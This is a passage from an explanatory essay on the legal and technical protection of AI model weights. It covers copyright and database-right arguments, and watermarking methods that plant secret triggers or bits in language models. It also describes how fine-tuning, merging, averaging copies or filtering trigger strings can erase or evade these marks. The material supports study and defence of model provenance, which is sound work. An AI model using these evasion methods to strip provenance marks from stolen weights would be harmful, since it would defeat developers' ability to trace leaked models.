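Copyright plainly covers films, photographs and karaoke recordings, so the rules above can help their owners, but it may not cover model weights. Henderson and Lemley (2025), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, argue that weights are probably unprotected in the United States for two reasons.

The first reason is that weights may lack a human author. The US Copyright Office requires a human to have exercised "creative control" over a work and "actually formed" its expressive elements. On that basis, it has refused to register pictures that people made by prompting an image generator. Developers choose the training data and methods, but an automated process then sets the individual weights. Henderson and Lemley consider developers' control over the weights at least as remote as a prompt writer's control over a picture.

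In *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, the federal appeals court in Washington held that a work must be "authored in the first instance by a human being" (NYSBA, *Assessing Human Authorship in AI-Generated Works*). The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in March 2026 (Dalton, Messick and Kilduff, 2026, *Human Authorship Is Still Central To Copyright Eligibility*). The case does not settle whether weights meet this requirement, because Thaler had described the picture at issue as the work of a machine alone. Alder would argue that its engineers made thousands of choices, but it would still have to show that these choices determined something expressive in the file, which is difficult when nobody can say what most of the numbers mean.

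The second reason is that weights are functional. US copyright does not extend to a procedure, process, system or method of operation, and weights are in effect instructions for turning an input into an output. A developer's best reply is that copyright protects object code, the ones and zeros of an ordinary program, even though it is also functional and people can't read it. Someone who downloads a model copies the whole file, just as a software pirate does. Henderson and Lemley answer that object code, unlike weights, is a translation of something a programmer wrote.

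That answer is convincing for the file as a whole but weaker for any part that a person set deliberately, such as the watermark. Even so, a pattern drawn from a random key is no more creative than an alphabetical list of subscribers, so watermarking a model is unlikely to make it a protected work.

Chambers agrees that copyright in weights is unlikely, while noting that no US court had squarely established it by mid-2026. Copyright can protect the program that runs a model, because people write it, and they can register it. But that registration would not help Alder much against Elm. Wolters Kluwer's *Are AI models’ weights protected databases?* points out that someone can run the same weights with different software, so Elm could take the weights, which are the valuable part, without copying the protected program.

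European law presents similar obstacles. According to a Wolters Kluwer post, the EU's highest court does not consider something original if its technical function entirely determines its form, and several European scholars have rejected copyright in models. The post instead proposes using the EU's separate database right, which rewards investment and does not require creativity. The right lasts 15 years and lets a database's maker forbid others from extracting or reusing a substantial part of it. If the right covered weights, a developer could also use it against fine-tuned versions that kept a substantial part of the original.

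The proposal faces two serious difficulties. First, a database must consist of independent items that keep their value when separated, but a single weight means nothing without the rest. The post relies on a case in which the court accepted a topographical map as a database and asked whether the extracted information had value for anyone interested in it. A hiker can use a single point on a map, but it is hard to think of anyone who would want a single weight. Second, the investment must go into collecting existing material, because the court does not count money spent on creating new data, and training looks much more like creation. The post suggests that the numbers already exist in some form in the training data, but by that reasoning almost any calculation would count as collecting. Even if the argument succeeded, only people and companies based in the EU would benefit.

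The United Kingdom may be a better place for a developer to sue. Its copyright statute treats the person who made the necessary arrangements for a computer-generated work as the author. Alder arranged the training, so it fits that description well, but it would still have to persuade a court that a table of numbers is an original literary work. AIMultiple notes that a report has proposed abolishing the rule, though it remains in force unless Parliament acts.

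Whether weights are a work is a separate question from whether they contain copies of other people's works. On the second question, the US Copyright Office favours copyright owners. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) says the Office declared, without support from any case, that whatever a model's weights contain is a fixed copy. A German court took a similar view in a case that the music rights society GEMA brought against OpenAI. *We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright* (2026) disputes the technical basis for that view, arguing that recovering a text from a model does not necessarily show that the model holds a copy. In *Getty Images v. Stability AI*, the UK High Court did not regard the image generator's weights as an infringing copy.

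This dispute suggests an indirect way for a developer to claim copyright. Suppose Alder's engineers write a short story and train the model to recite it in response to a secret phrase. The story would be both a black-box watermark and a literary work with human authors. If a model that can recite a story contains a copy of it, anyone who copies the weights also copies the story, and Alder could sue over that copying.

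The tactic has drawbacks. The court might award little for a story that nobody was meant to read, and fine-tuning could erase the story. Alder would also help its opponents by arguing that a model stores a copyrighted work. Henderson and Lemley note, in discussing a different claim, that AI companies are denying this about their own models in lawsuits against them. A company defending such a lawsuit would be unwise to bring this claim.

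For now, most developers who want to protect their weights have to use trade secret law and contracts. Trade secret law does not require the weights to have an author, but they must have value because they are secret, and the owner must have taken reasonable steps to keep them secret. Recipient marks could count as one of those steps, but a developer that publishes its weights gives up that secrecy.

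Publishing the weights also weakens the contract. An open-source licence usually works by granting permission that copyright law requires, and withdrawing it if the user breaks the terms. Henderson and Lemley argue that withdrawing permission has no effect if nobody needs it to copy the weights. The developer could still sue someone who had accepted the terms and broken them, but a person who gets the file from a third party may never have agreed to anything. An evidence clause in an open licence would fail against that person for the same reason. According to the same article, as of 2025 developers had suspended accounts for breaches of their terms of use, but none had sought damages or a court order.

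### Secret marks as names and notices

Even if a court accepted weights as a work, a secret watermark would fit poorly with the rule about names. Article 15 of the Berne Convention requires the name to appear on the work in the usual manner, but only the holder of a key can read the watermark. The rule makes sense because a public name, unlike a claim hidden in 10,000 weights, gives rivals a chance to object. If someone else's name had been on a novel for ten years, the real author would probably have complained.

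The Convention accepts a pseudonym only if it leaves no doubt about the author's identity. A watermark doesn't meet that test even if it is treated as a coded signature, because it identifies nobody until the developer produces the key. Publishing the key would solve that problem, but it would also show everyone which weights to alter. Alder could more simply put its name in the documentation and licence files that come with the model. It needs that visible name for the presumption, but because anyone can delete those files, it also needs the hidden mark as evidence of where a stripped copy came from.

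Section 1202 seems more promising because it covers digital information and symbols that refer to an owner, but it is uncertain whether a secret mark qualifies. The information must be "conveyed" in connection with copies of the work, and Bersh describes the section's purpose as making sure that later users know the terms of use, which they can't learn from a hidden mark. A recipient mark has an additional problem because the definition excludes personally identifying information about the user of a copy. That exclusion would cover a mark naming one of Cedar's employees but might not cover one naming Cedar itself.

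The defendant must also have removed the mark intentionally. If Elm fine-tunes the model on medical notes and the mark happens to fade, Elm has not intentionally removed it, particularly if it didn't know the mark existed. If Elm runs a program designed to erase watermarks, its intent is clear. Cases between these two are harder, such as when a developer compresses a model to run on a phone and suspects that this will damage any mark. Alder would have to prove what Elm was trying to do, even though the same damaged weights could result whether or not Elm meant to remove the mark.

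The Ninth Circuit's *Doe v. GitHub, Inc.* adds another limit. Programmers complained that GitHub's coding assistant reproduced their code without the authors' names and licence terms. On September 16, 2026, the court upheld the dismissal of their claim. It held that the assistant had created new works that never contained this information, rather than removing it from an existing copy. They also argued that the defendants had removed the information while preparing the training data, but the court refused to consider this argument because the programmers had raised it too late.

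By that reasoning, someone who trains a new model on the answers of Alder's model has removed nothing, because the new model never contained Alder's mark. Someone who downloads Alder's weights and removes the mark comes much closer to what the section forbids, because they have altered a copy that carried the information. A defendant could still argue that heavy fine-tuning had produced a new work, and the Ninth Circuit did not have to decide when that happens.

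Barry Sookman reports that in December 2025 a federal judge in New York allowed the publisher Ziff Davis to proceed with its claim that OpenAI had stripped ownership information from articles when it built its training datasets. It was enough at that stage to allege that OpenAI knew, or should have known, that removing the information could make it easier for OpenAI's users to infringe copyright. The ruling suggests that a developer's similar claim could survive an early motion to dismiss, but the developer would have to prove the alleged knowledge at trial.

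The second knowledge requirement is the decisive difficulty, because the removal must help or hide an infringement of a right under the copyright statute. If copyright does not protect weights, copying them infringes no such right, so there is no infringement to help or hide. Section 1202 may let a photographer avoid some of the usual proof about a picture with little originality, but it is unlikely to help Alder if weights are not protected at all. A court that applied the requirement as loosely as Bersh describes might overlook this problem, but a competent defendant would point it out.

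Article 7 of the EU's Directive 2001/29 contains a similar ban, which expressly covers infringement of the database right as well as copyright. So a European developer that showed that the database right covers its model weights could also object to people who knowingly erased its marks.

Section 1201, another part of the 1998 Act, forbids people to bypass technical measures that control access to a copyrighted work, but a watermark is not such a measure. In the Ziff Davis case, the judge held that a file used to ask web crawlers to stay away from a site did not control access any more than a "keep off the grass" sign does. A watermark does even less to control access, because it doesn't block copying or even include a request not to copy.

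The table below sets out how each rule works for films, music and photographs, and how far it would carry over to weights.

| Rule | What it does for films, music and photographs | Does it carry over to weights? |
|---|---|---|
| The claimant must prove a protected, human-authored work | Usually easy, though Feist's opponent and Palladium both failed | Probably not met in the US; doubtful under EU copyright; arguable in the UK while its rule on computer-generated works lasts |
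| Access and similarity support an inference of copying | Planted errors and watermarks can supply telling similarities | Yes, if the detector is reliable and the developer fixed the key beforehand; a copyright claim still needs a protected work |
| A name on the work creates a presumption of authorship | Spares the author from proving who made the work | A secret mark is unlikely to count; a visible name could, if weights are a work |
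| A US registration certificate is preliminary proof of a valid copyright | Shifts the burden to the defendant if the owner registered in time | Useful for the software that runs the model; doubtful for the weights |
| Section 1202 bans removing copyright management information | Protects names, notices and licence terms | Deliberate scrubbing is the best case, but it fails if copying weights infringes no copyright |
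| A licence makes a mark binding proof | Can settle which customer's copy leaked, if the customer may offer contrary evidence | Yes, against a licensee such as Cedar; not against Elm, a thief or a defendant in a criminal trial |

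## How is a mark put into weights, and what does a detector measure?

If a court orders Elm to hand over its weights, Alder's expert will run a detector on them and report a number, such as how many bits of a hidden message it recovered correctly. The number means little unless the expert can say how high it would be for a model that Alder never marked, which depends on how Alder made the mark. A developer can write a message into the weights, train the model to give secret answers, bias its choice of words, or put a different code in each customer's copy.

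### Bits written into the weights

In *Embedding Watermarks into Deep Neural Networks* (2017), Uchida, Nagai and colleagues introduced the idea of hiding a message in a neural network's weights. Their network sorted small pictures into ten categories, and the message was 256 bits long, each bit a 0 or a 1. One option was to store each bit in a single weight, positive for 1 and negative for 0, but this drove many weights to unusual values, which could alert anyone who plotted them.

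It worked better to spread every bit across a whole layer of the network. The key is a table *X* of random numbers, with one row for each bit. To read bit *j*, the examiner multiplies each weight *w<sub>i</sub>* by the number in the same position in row *j*, adds up the products and looks at the sign:

bit *j* = 1 if Σ<sub>*i*</sub> *X<sub>ji</sub>w<sub>i</sub>* ≥ 0, and 0 otherwise

Suppose a layer has only three weights, 0.2, −0.5 and 0.1, and the row is 1, 0.4, −2. The weighted sum is 0.2 − 0.2 − 0.2 = −0.2, so the bit is 0. If the bit should be 1, lowering the third weight to −0.05 raises the sum to 0.1.

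Making such changes to a finished network damages it. When Uchida and colleagues edited a trained network until every bit was right, its error rate on pictures rose from 8.04 to 10.57 per cent. They therefore wrote the message during training, which works by repeatedly adjusting the weights to reduce a measure of error, *E*<sub>0</sub>. They added a second term:

*E*(*w*) = *E*<sub>0</sub>(*w*) + λ*E<sub>R</sub>*(*w*)

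*E<sub>R</sub>* is large when the weights give the wrong bits and small when they clearly give the right ones, and λ sets how heavily *E<sub>R</sub>* counts in training. Many different sets of weights perform about equally well, so training can usually find one that also encodes the message. The marked network's error rate was 7.97 per cent, about the same as the unmarked network's.

All 256 bits shared the same 576 numbers, which Uchida and colleagues got by averaging the layer's weights. *A survey of deep neural network watermarking techniques* (2021) explains that the bits don't corrupt one another because long rows of random numbers are almost unrelated, so raising one bit's sum barely changes the others. But a message with more bits than the layer has averaged weights is hard to fit without harming the network.

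To check for this kind of mark, an examiner needs the suspect weights and the key. The test statistic is the number of matching bits. A match supports the lineage claim. It can also support the copy claim if each recipient's file carries a different message, a use Uchida and colleagues anticipated.

Newer methods have replaced earlier ones for language models, partly because retraining a large model just to mark it is expensive. In *Invariant-based Robust Weights Watermark for Large Language Models*, Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2025) mark a model without training it. They choose 50 rows of the table that stores a list of numbers for each token and change a few numbers in each row. They solve for values that bring the result close to zero when the row is combined with certain other weights in an order set by the key. The examiner repeats the calculation with many random orders and counts the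 row as a hit if the key's result is among the fifth closest to zero. An unrelated model should score about 10 hits out of 50, and Guo and colleagues require 30 for a match.

### How surprising is a match?

Suppose Alder wrote a random 64-bit message into its model by a method like Uchida's, and its expert now reads 64 bits from Elm's. If the two models are unrelated, each bit is like a coin toss, and about 32 should match. The probability of at least *m* matches is

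P(at least *m*) = Σ<sub>*k*=*m*</sub><sup>64</sup> C(64, *k*) / 2<sup>64</sup>

where C(64, *k*) is the number of ways to choose which *k* of the 64 bits match. For *m* = 56, about 5.13 billion of the 18.4 quintillion possible patterns qualify, a probability of about 2.8 in 10 billion. For *m* = 44 it is about 0.002, or one in 540.

Alder can't require all 64 bits to match, because fine-tuning or compression may have flipped some of them. A lower threshold catches more altered copies but also more unrelated models. If Alder scanned a million unrelated models, it could expect around 1,800 of them to match at least 44 bits, but the chance of any matching at least 56 would be about one in 3,600.

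The formula assumes that each bit of an unrelated model has an even chance of matching and that the bits are independent, so one match does not make another more likely. A properly random key satisfies both assumptions. Each row of Uchida's table is a separate random draw, so if Alder drew the table without reference to Elm's model, each sum is as likely to be positive as negative, whatever patterns Elm's weights contain. The assumptions would fail if an expert tried several keys and reported the best, or if a developer chose a key after seeing the suspect model. A dated record of the key can rule out the second problem.

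A poorly designed mark also makes the chance calculation wrong. Suppose Alder's message had only 16 random bits, each stored four times in weights that usually have the same sign. An unrelated model would then match or miss four bits at once. Getting at least 56 matches would require matching at least 14 of the 16 groups, which has a probability of about 0.002. The expert would report the same 56 out of 64, but an unrelated model would be about 7.5 million times as likely to score that high by chance as it would with 64 independent bits.

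Nobody can check a figure like 2.8 in 10 billion by testing unmarked models, because there aren't enough models in the world. But random keys are easy to generate, so an expert could draw a million of them, try each on the same unmarked model, and see whether about 1,800 match at least 44 bits, as the formula predicts. Uchida and colleagues report one result of this kind, in which an unmarked network got 53.1 per cent of the 256 bits wrong. About 120 bits therefore matched, close to the expected 128.

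The risk of a false match grows with the number of recipients. If Alder has sold 100,000 differently marked copies, it has 100,000 messages to compare with any stray file. For the method of Guo and colleagues, the probability that one wrong customer's key scores 30 hits out of 50 is about 7 in 10 billion. With 100,000 customers, they put the chance that at least one wrong key does so at 0.007 per cent. This figure is calculated by assuming that the 50 rows pass or fail independently, rather than measured on real models.

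False matches can also cluster. If a popular unmarked model happened to match 44 of Alder's bits, many models fine-tuned from it would match about as well. If an expert found 500 such models, their matches would all stem from the same coincidence.

### Secret questions with fixed answers

An examiner needs the weights to read the bits, but Elm may only let outsiders use its chatbot. In *Turning Your Weakness Into a Strength*, Adi, Baum and colleagues (2018) developed a mark that an examiner can check by querying the model. They took 100 abstract images and gave each a random label, so a picture of coloured shapes might be labelled "automobile". They then trained an image classifier on these pairs along with its ordinary training pictures, adding two of the abstract images to each batch.

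The marked classifiers gave the chosen label for all 100 secret images, and their accuracy on ordinary pictures barely changed. An unmarked classifier with ten possible labels gave the chosen label for 7 of the images, and one with 100 possible labels did so for 1. The detector counts how many of the secret images the suspect model gives the chosen label. With ten labels, an unrelated model should match about 10 out of 100 by luck, and its chance of matching 30 or more is less than one in four million by the binomial formula.

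The random labels protect this calculation as a random key does. An unmarked classifier may well give most abstract pictures the same label, say "frog", but it would still match only about a tenth of the secret labels, because only about a tenth of them are "frog". If a developer chose labels that seemed to suit the pictures, an unrelated model might agree with many of them, and the formula would exaggerate the strength of the match.

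The examiner needs the secret images, their labels and some way to query the model. But anyone who sees the images and labels can use them to train the model to stop giving those labels. Adi and colleagues suggest having a judge act as a trusted third party, or making several sets of images and revealing one at a time. They also outline a cryptographic proof that the model gives the right labels, which doesn't reveal the images.

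For a language model, the simplest equivalent is a strange phrase with a fixed reply, but nonsense questions are easy to notice. *EditMark* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) instead uses ordinary mathematical questions with many correct answers. One asks for five random integers that satisfy (*x* − 0)(*x* − 101) < 0. Any five different numbers from 1 to 100 are correct, and they can be listed in about 9 billion ways, so a single answer could in principle carry 33 bits. The developer edits the weights so that the model gives the list that encodes the developer's message. Li and colleagues embedded 32-bit messages in under 20 seconds, compared with nearly two hours for fine-tuning, and recovered them every time from models that had not been altered afterwards.

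The estimate of 33 bits assumes that an unmarked model is equally likely to give any of the lists. A real model asked for random numbers will probably favour some over others. If the secret answer were 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, many unmarked models might produce it. Drawing the message at random makes such a predictable answer unlikely. An expert can also put the same questions to unmarked models and count how often they give the secret answers.

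Secret questions can support a claim that one model was derived from another. A 32-bit message could also support a claim about which customer's copy a model came from, because it has room for more than 4 billion customer numbers, at least if customers don't compare their files. *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2025) argues for planting many more secret questions in a model, partly because users might band together to evade detection.

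### A signal in ordinary text

If the bank has only the scam messages, and no model to inspect or query, only an output watermark can help. Suppose the mark favours a secret half of the vocabulary, known as the green tokens. A 200-token passage from another source should contain about 100 green tokens, and the chance of 140 or more is less than one in 100 million. As before, this calculation treats the tokens as independent coin tosses, but repeated phrases can make them less independent.

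*OpenStamp* makes green tokens more likely by adding an offset to *W*, the last table of weights. The offset is the product of three smaller tables. The first groups contexts with similar meanings, the second uses the group to choose a green list from a fixed set, and the third raises the scores of the tokens on that list. Because similar meanings lead to similar lists, the signal often survives rewording. After a separate language model had paraphrased the marked text, the detector still caught 91 per cent of passages from one marked model and 79 per cent from another, with a threshold that flagged 1 per cent of unmarked passages.

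Its detector does not count green tokens. It compares how probable each token is under the marked model and under the original unmarked one, and averages the logarithm of the ratio over all *T* tokens:

LLR = (1/*T*) Σ<sub>*t*</sub> log [*p*<sub>marked</sub>(*x<sub>t</sub>*) / *p*<sub>original</sub>(*x<sub>t</sub>*)]

Each probability takes account of the text before the token. An average of 0.1 over 200 tokens means that the passage is about 485 million times as probable under the marked model as under the original. This does not settle who wrote the scam messages, because the ratio compares only those two models. Only Alder has the original, so the defence would more likely say that a person or another company's model wrote them, and the ratio does not give the probability of the text in either case.

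*OpenStamp* acknowledges that the typical score of unmarked text depends on where the text came from, so no single formula can convert a score into the probability of a false match. The developer has to set the threshold by testing samples of unmarked text. On 200-token passages, the method detected at least 99.9 per cent of marked text from one model at a false positive rate of 1 per cent. The best competing method for open models detected about 87 per cent at a comparable quality of writing.

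A false positive rate of 1 per cent may be good enough for sorting evidence but not for accusing anyone. The tests also include results at 0.1 per cent, but the main set had only 500 unmarked passages, too few to confirm a rate that low. Even with no false alarms in 500, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 0.6 per cent. Those passages were also news articles, which are not much like messages from a bank.

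An examiner needs the text, the marked model and the original weights to run the test. The developer must keep the original weights private, because anyone with both sets could subtract one from the other and remove the offset. The method is therefore useless for a model whose unmarked weights are already public. A court-appointed expert would have to either get confidential access to the original weights or rely on a detector that Alder runs.

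A match suggests that the text came from Alder's model or one descended from it, which supports a form of lineage. It does not support the copy claim, because every published copy has the same offset.

### A different code for each recipient

Recipient marks are vulnerable to customers who combine their files. If Birch and Cedar average theirs, the resulting model should work as well as either original, with both marks weakened. *DeepMarks* (Chen, Darvish Rohani and Koushanfar, 2018) addresses this with codes that leave a recognisable trace when customers mix them.

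In their example, seven customers each have a seven-digit code. The developer writes each 1 into the weights as +1 and each 0 as −1, using a secret random table much like Uchida's. Customers 6 and 7 then average their copies:

| | Code position 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer 6 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Customer 7 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Average of the written values | +1 | +1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
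| What the detector reads | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Where the two customers' codes differ, +1 and −1 cancel out. The detector counts a position as 1 only if its value is above 0.85, so it reads 1 only where both customers had a 1. The developer chose the codes so that only this pair produces 1100000, and the result therefore identifies both customers.

Chen and colleagues tested a longer code with 31 customers on small image classifiers. In 10,000 simulated groups of each size, the detector identified every colluder in groups of up to five and flagged nobody else. In larger groups, it also flagged innocent customers, and the share of colluders it found eventually fell to 19 per cent. A developer therefore has to guess in advance how many customers might work together.

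DeepMarks also requires a separate round of training for each customer's copy, which would take a lot of computation for a large language model. Liu, Shin and Wang (2026), in *Plug-and-Play Multi-Licensee Robust Watermarking for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs*, train the parts of the code once and then assemble them for each licensee. Their method is for mixture-of-experts models, which contain many small sub-networks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them. Many leading language models now have this design.

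In the standard version, a licensee's code has 16 positions, each holding one of four symbols. The developer trains 64 small sets of weight changes, one for each symbol in each position, and makes a licensee's copy by adding the 16 sets for that licensee's code to the original weights. Each position also has a secret trigger, a string of rare characters or made-up words. When the trigger appears in a prompt, the router sends the last token to an expert that stands for the symbol in that position.

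An examiner with access to the weights can read the code in two ways. The first is to enter the triggers and measure how much more often the router picks each designated expert than it does in the original model. The second is to subtract the original weights from the suspect model's and estimate how much of each of the 64 sets the difference contains. In unaltered copies, this estimate was above 0.9998 for sets that were present and about 0.0001 for absent ones. Both methods identified the right licensee every time, even with 10,000 licensees.

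On average, the marked models kept about 97 per cent of the originals' accuracy on tests of mathematics, programming, facts and reading, but one model's mathematics score fell from 67.4 to 62.7 per cent.

When licensees average their copies, the examiner sees a mixture of symbols in each position. With two copies, a position might show half of one symbol and half of another. The detector looks for a group of licensees whose codes would produce those proportions. The table gives the largest groups in which it identified every colluder in every trial.

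| Code | 100 licensees | 1,000 licensees | 10,000 licensees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 positions, 4 symbols | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| 16 positions, 4 symbols | 20 | 8 | 5 |
| 32 positions, 4 symbols | 64 | 16 | 8 |
| 12 positions, 16 symbols | 64 | 50 | 20 |

The task gets harder with more licensees because more groups of them could produce the same mixture. When the evidence is ambiguous, the detector identifies nobody, which is right if the result may lead to an accusation. Guo and colleagues' method, which also gives each user a separate key, could identify up to eight colluders in one setting.

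These results are for plain averaging. Guo and colleagues mention that colluders could also cut and paste parts of different copies, or take the highest or middle value of each weight. The method of Liu and colleagues also depends on keeping the original weights secret, but they tested it on models whose unmarked weights anyone can download. If a company sold marked copies of such a model, each buyer could compare their copy with the unmarked version.

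Of these marks, only the recipient code is designed mainly for the copy claim. It also supports the lineage claim, because an unrelated model should carry no code. A file containing a mixture of Birch's and Cedar's codes shows that someone had both copies. Birch and Cedar may have cooperated, but an intruder who broke into a hosting company they both used would have had the same two files. The evidence therefore does not support Liu and colleagues' suggestion that identifying one colluder is enough to hold the whole group accountable.

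### When the suspect model sits behind a service

If Elm keeps the file on its own server and sells only answers, Alder has to rely on black-box detection until a court orders Elm to hand over the weights.

Liu and colleagues tried to read complete codes from 240 marked test cases by sending prompts with the secret triggers. They recovered 239 when the service also returned the probabilities of its possible next tokens. When it returned only text, they recovered 234, using 128 queries for each copy. A single wrong symbol would usually produce a code that belongs to nobody, because even 10,000 licensees use only a tiny fraction of the 4.3 billion possible codes. Most errors would therefore leave Alder without a suspect rather than implicate the wrong licensee.

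The false positive rate is much less certain. Before accepting a code, the detector checks whether the marked version of the model fits the suspect model's answers better than the original does. Liu and colleagues report no false positives, but the only unmarked models they tested were the originals. When the detector has the full probabilities, a marked version can never fit an original's answers better than the original does, so those tests could not have produced a false positive. A competitor's model might, by chance, resemble one of the marked versions slightly more than it resembles the original. A court would want to know how often this happens, but the experiment did not measure it.

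Elm also controls everything that passes between Alder and the model. It could delete strange strings from prompts, which would disable triggers made of rare characters, or refuse to answer questions that look like tests. Li's mathematical questions and *OpenStamp*'s ordinary text would be harder to block. Because of these defences, failing to find the mark through a chatbot is weak evidence that it isn't there.

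Even a clear match in a chatbot's answers leaves open explanations that inspecting the weights would rule out. For example, Elm's chatbot might be passing customers' questions to a service that Cedar runs under its licence. The answers would then carry Alder's mark and Cedar's code, although Elm had never held the weights. That might breach Cedar's licence, but it would not mean that the weights had leaked.

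Elm might also have trained its own model on text that Alder's model wrote. One of the comparison methods in *OpenStamp* deliberately transfers an output watermark this way, training a second model on marked text until it produces the mark itself. Alder's signal in Elm's answers could therefore mean that Elm copied the model's writing and not its weights. This explanation is less likely if Elm's model gives the expected answers to secret questions, since a new model is unlikely to learn answers that never appeared in its training text.

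Liu and colleagues recommend inspecting the weights where possible and using queries for a preliminary review or as supporting evidence. Elm can record every prompt it receives, so any question Alder uses to justify a request for the weights may no longer work by the time an independent expert repeats the test. Alder should therefore keep some of its secret questions in reserve.

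## How much of a mark survives when the model is changed?

In the invented case, someone fine-tuned Alder's model on scam transcripts before the police found it, so Alder's marks had to survive that training. People routinely change the open models they download, and *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs* (Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues, 2025) identifies three other common changes. Quantisation stores each weight less precisely so that the model fits on a cheaper machine. Pruning sets some of the weights to zero. Merging combines the weights of several models, for example to make one that is good at both German and mathematics. In the paper's tests of the text watermarks then available for open models, most withstood some of these changes but none withstood all of them.

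People also distil models, which means training a new model on an old one's answers. Many people who do these things don't know that a mark exists, so it can disappear without anyone trying to remove it.

### Marks read from text

*OpenMarkX* reports detailed recent results for marks detected in a model's writing. Its method trains the model to resist the changes most likely to erase its preference for certain tokens. The researchers altered a marked version of Llama 3 8B, an open language model, and counted how often a detector recognised its 200-token passages. The table gives the percentage recognised at false positive rates of 5 and 1 per cent, next to the best result from three earlier methods.

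| Change to the marked model | New method (5%) | New method (1%) | Best earlier method (5%) | Best earlier method (1%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99 | 92 | 96 | 84 |
| Quantisation to 4 bits per weight | 94 | 79 | 94 | 81 |
| Pruning half the weights | 96 | 84 | 93 | 80 |
| Equal merge with the unmarked original | 57 | 28 | 34 | 14 |
| 300 steps of fine-tuning on mathematics | 70 | 43 | 48 | 22 |
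| 1,500 steps of fine-tuning on mathematics | 37 | 17 | 23 | 8 |

Quantisation and pruning do little damage to the watermark because they barely change how the model writes. Fine-tuning does more damage because the secret tokens are no more common than usual in ordinary text, so a model trained on it gradually stops overusing them. At the prices Casper and colleagues gave, 1,500 steps of fine-tuning would probably cost tens of dollars at most.

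These percentages are detection rates for individual passages. If Alder could get 1,000 passages from a suspect model after 1,500 steps of fine-tuning, it could expect the detector to flag about 370 of them, compared with about 50 from an unmarked model, which would clearly distinguish the two. A bank with a single fraudulent email has only one passage to test, and the detector would probably miss the mark.

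Pooling passages works only if the false positive rate is accurate for the kind of text being tested. The researchers set their threshold using human writing from the web. At a nominal rate of 1 per cent, the detector wrongly flagged 1.06 per cent of other human text, 1.28 per cent of text from the unmarked Llama model and 0.82 per cent of text from a different model. These rates are all close to 1 per cent, but none was measured on text from a model fine-tuned to impersonate a bank. Alder's expert should also fine-tune an unmarked model on similar material and run the detector on its output.

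The subject of the fine-tuning also matters. Scharff, Gloaguen and colleagues (2026), in *Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging*, fine-tuned marked models on subjects such as mathematics and German. At a false positive rate of 1 per cent, detection fell from about 98 per cent to between 15 and 25 per cent on the subject of the fine-tuning, and to between 28 and 40 per cent on other subjects. This is a problem for Alder, because the criminal trained the model on the same kind of writing as the scam messages. Alder's expert might find the mark more easily by asking the seized model to write about an unrelated subject, such as recipes.

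Merging can also erase a mark unintentionally. People have shared more than 40,000 merged models on Hugging Face, and merging a marked model with an unmarked one weakens the mark. To counter this, Scharff and colleagues repeatedly mixed their model with the unmarked original during training and adjusted it until the mixture was marked too. With one common merging technique, this raised detection by an average of 25 percentage points over standard training, and by up to 51. When they merged two fine-tuned descendants of the marked model, detection was higher than in either descendant alone, probably because both still carried the same mark while their separate fine-tunings had moved the weights in different directions.

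Results for one model may not hold for another. *Watermarking for Byzantine Robust LLM Training* (2026) compares three families of language models. At the weaker of two watermark settings, longer fine-tuning and pruning each made the mark in Pythia undetectable, while the mark in Qwen survived every test. At the stronger setting, the mark remained detectable in every combination of model, data and attack. The paper counts a mark as detectable if an unmarked model would score as high less than once in 20 tests. After heavy pruning, an unmarked model would match the score of the weakest surviving mark about once in 54 tests, which is enough to show that some signal remains but would be a poor basis for an accusation.

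### Marks read from inside the model

Marks that an examiner reads from the weights, or from the model's internal calculations, have done much better. *SEAL* (Dai, Li and colleagues, 2025) hides a message in facts that a model has already learned. A language model represents the word "Paris" internally as a long list of numbers. *SEAL* edits the weights so that this list moves towards one of two secret patterns, which stand for 0 and 1, while the model still gives France as the country whose capital is Paris. Each fact carries one bit. To erase the message, an attacker would have to disturb how the model represents facts it needs, without knowing which facts carry the bits.

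The paper tested messages on six language models subjected to fine-tuning, quantisation, merging and a form of distillation. On average, only about 1 per cent of the bits came out wrong. The exact average is unclear because the introduction gives 0.95 per cent for white-box detection and 1.21 per cent for black-box detection, while the results section gives 0.69 per cent overall and 0.95 per cent as the white-box maximum. The highest error rate was 4.1 per cent, for black-box detection after merging.

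For legal disputes, Dai and colleagues recommend accepting a match only if every bit is right. Even with an error rate of 1 per cent, nearly half of all 64-bit messages would fail that test if errors were independent. A court could tolerate a few errors with little added risk of a false match, because the chance that an unrelated model would match at least 61 of 64 random bits is about 2.4 in a quadrillion. Dai and colleagues also suggest adding spare bits so that the detector can correct small errors.

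*SAME* (Song, Shen and colleagues, 2026) assigns every token a secret, random list of numbers that can stand in for its usual one, and trains the model to respond to prompts in either form. When the owner asks in the secret form which watermark the model carries, the model replies with a fixed marker word.

The marked model gave the expected reply every time after being fine-tuned separately on each of nine datasets. Song and colleagues fine-tuned one model on four tasks in succession. The quality of its answers to secret prompts did not fall substantially, and rose and fell with that of its ordinary answers. This test measured answer quality rather than how often the model gave the marker word, so it is weaker evidence about the fixed reply. To check for the mark, the examiner must be able to feed lists of numbers directly into the model. An ordinary chatbot accepts only text, so Alder could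 use this mark on seized weights but not on Elm's website.

*Hashed Watermark as a Filter* (2025) reports the same resilience in image classifiers, with 100 per cent detection of a mark in the weights after every fine-tuning test. Uchida's method suggests why such marks last. Fine-tuning changes the weights to suit the new data, and those changes are unrelated to the random numbers in the key, so most of them cancel out in the sum for each bit.

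*Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) describes a mark placed at right angles to the direction in which training on a sample of text would push the weights. The mark takes a tenth of a second to compute on one high-end processor, and its signal barely changed during fine-tuning. The paper does not test whether the mark survives deliberate attempts to remove it.

Distillation is different because the new model has weights of its own. A thief would train a fresh model on the marked model's answers. Dai and colleagues instead took a model that already carried the mark and trained it further on a teacher's knowledge, which is closer to fine-tuning. Song and colleagues did train a separate, smaller model on the marked model's answers. When they gave it prompts in the secret vocabulary, it produced gibberish, and they found no reliable transfer of the mark. Text marks, however,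 can carry over through distillation.

### When someone wants the mark gone

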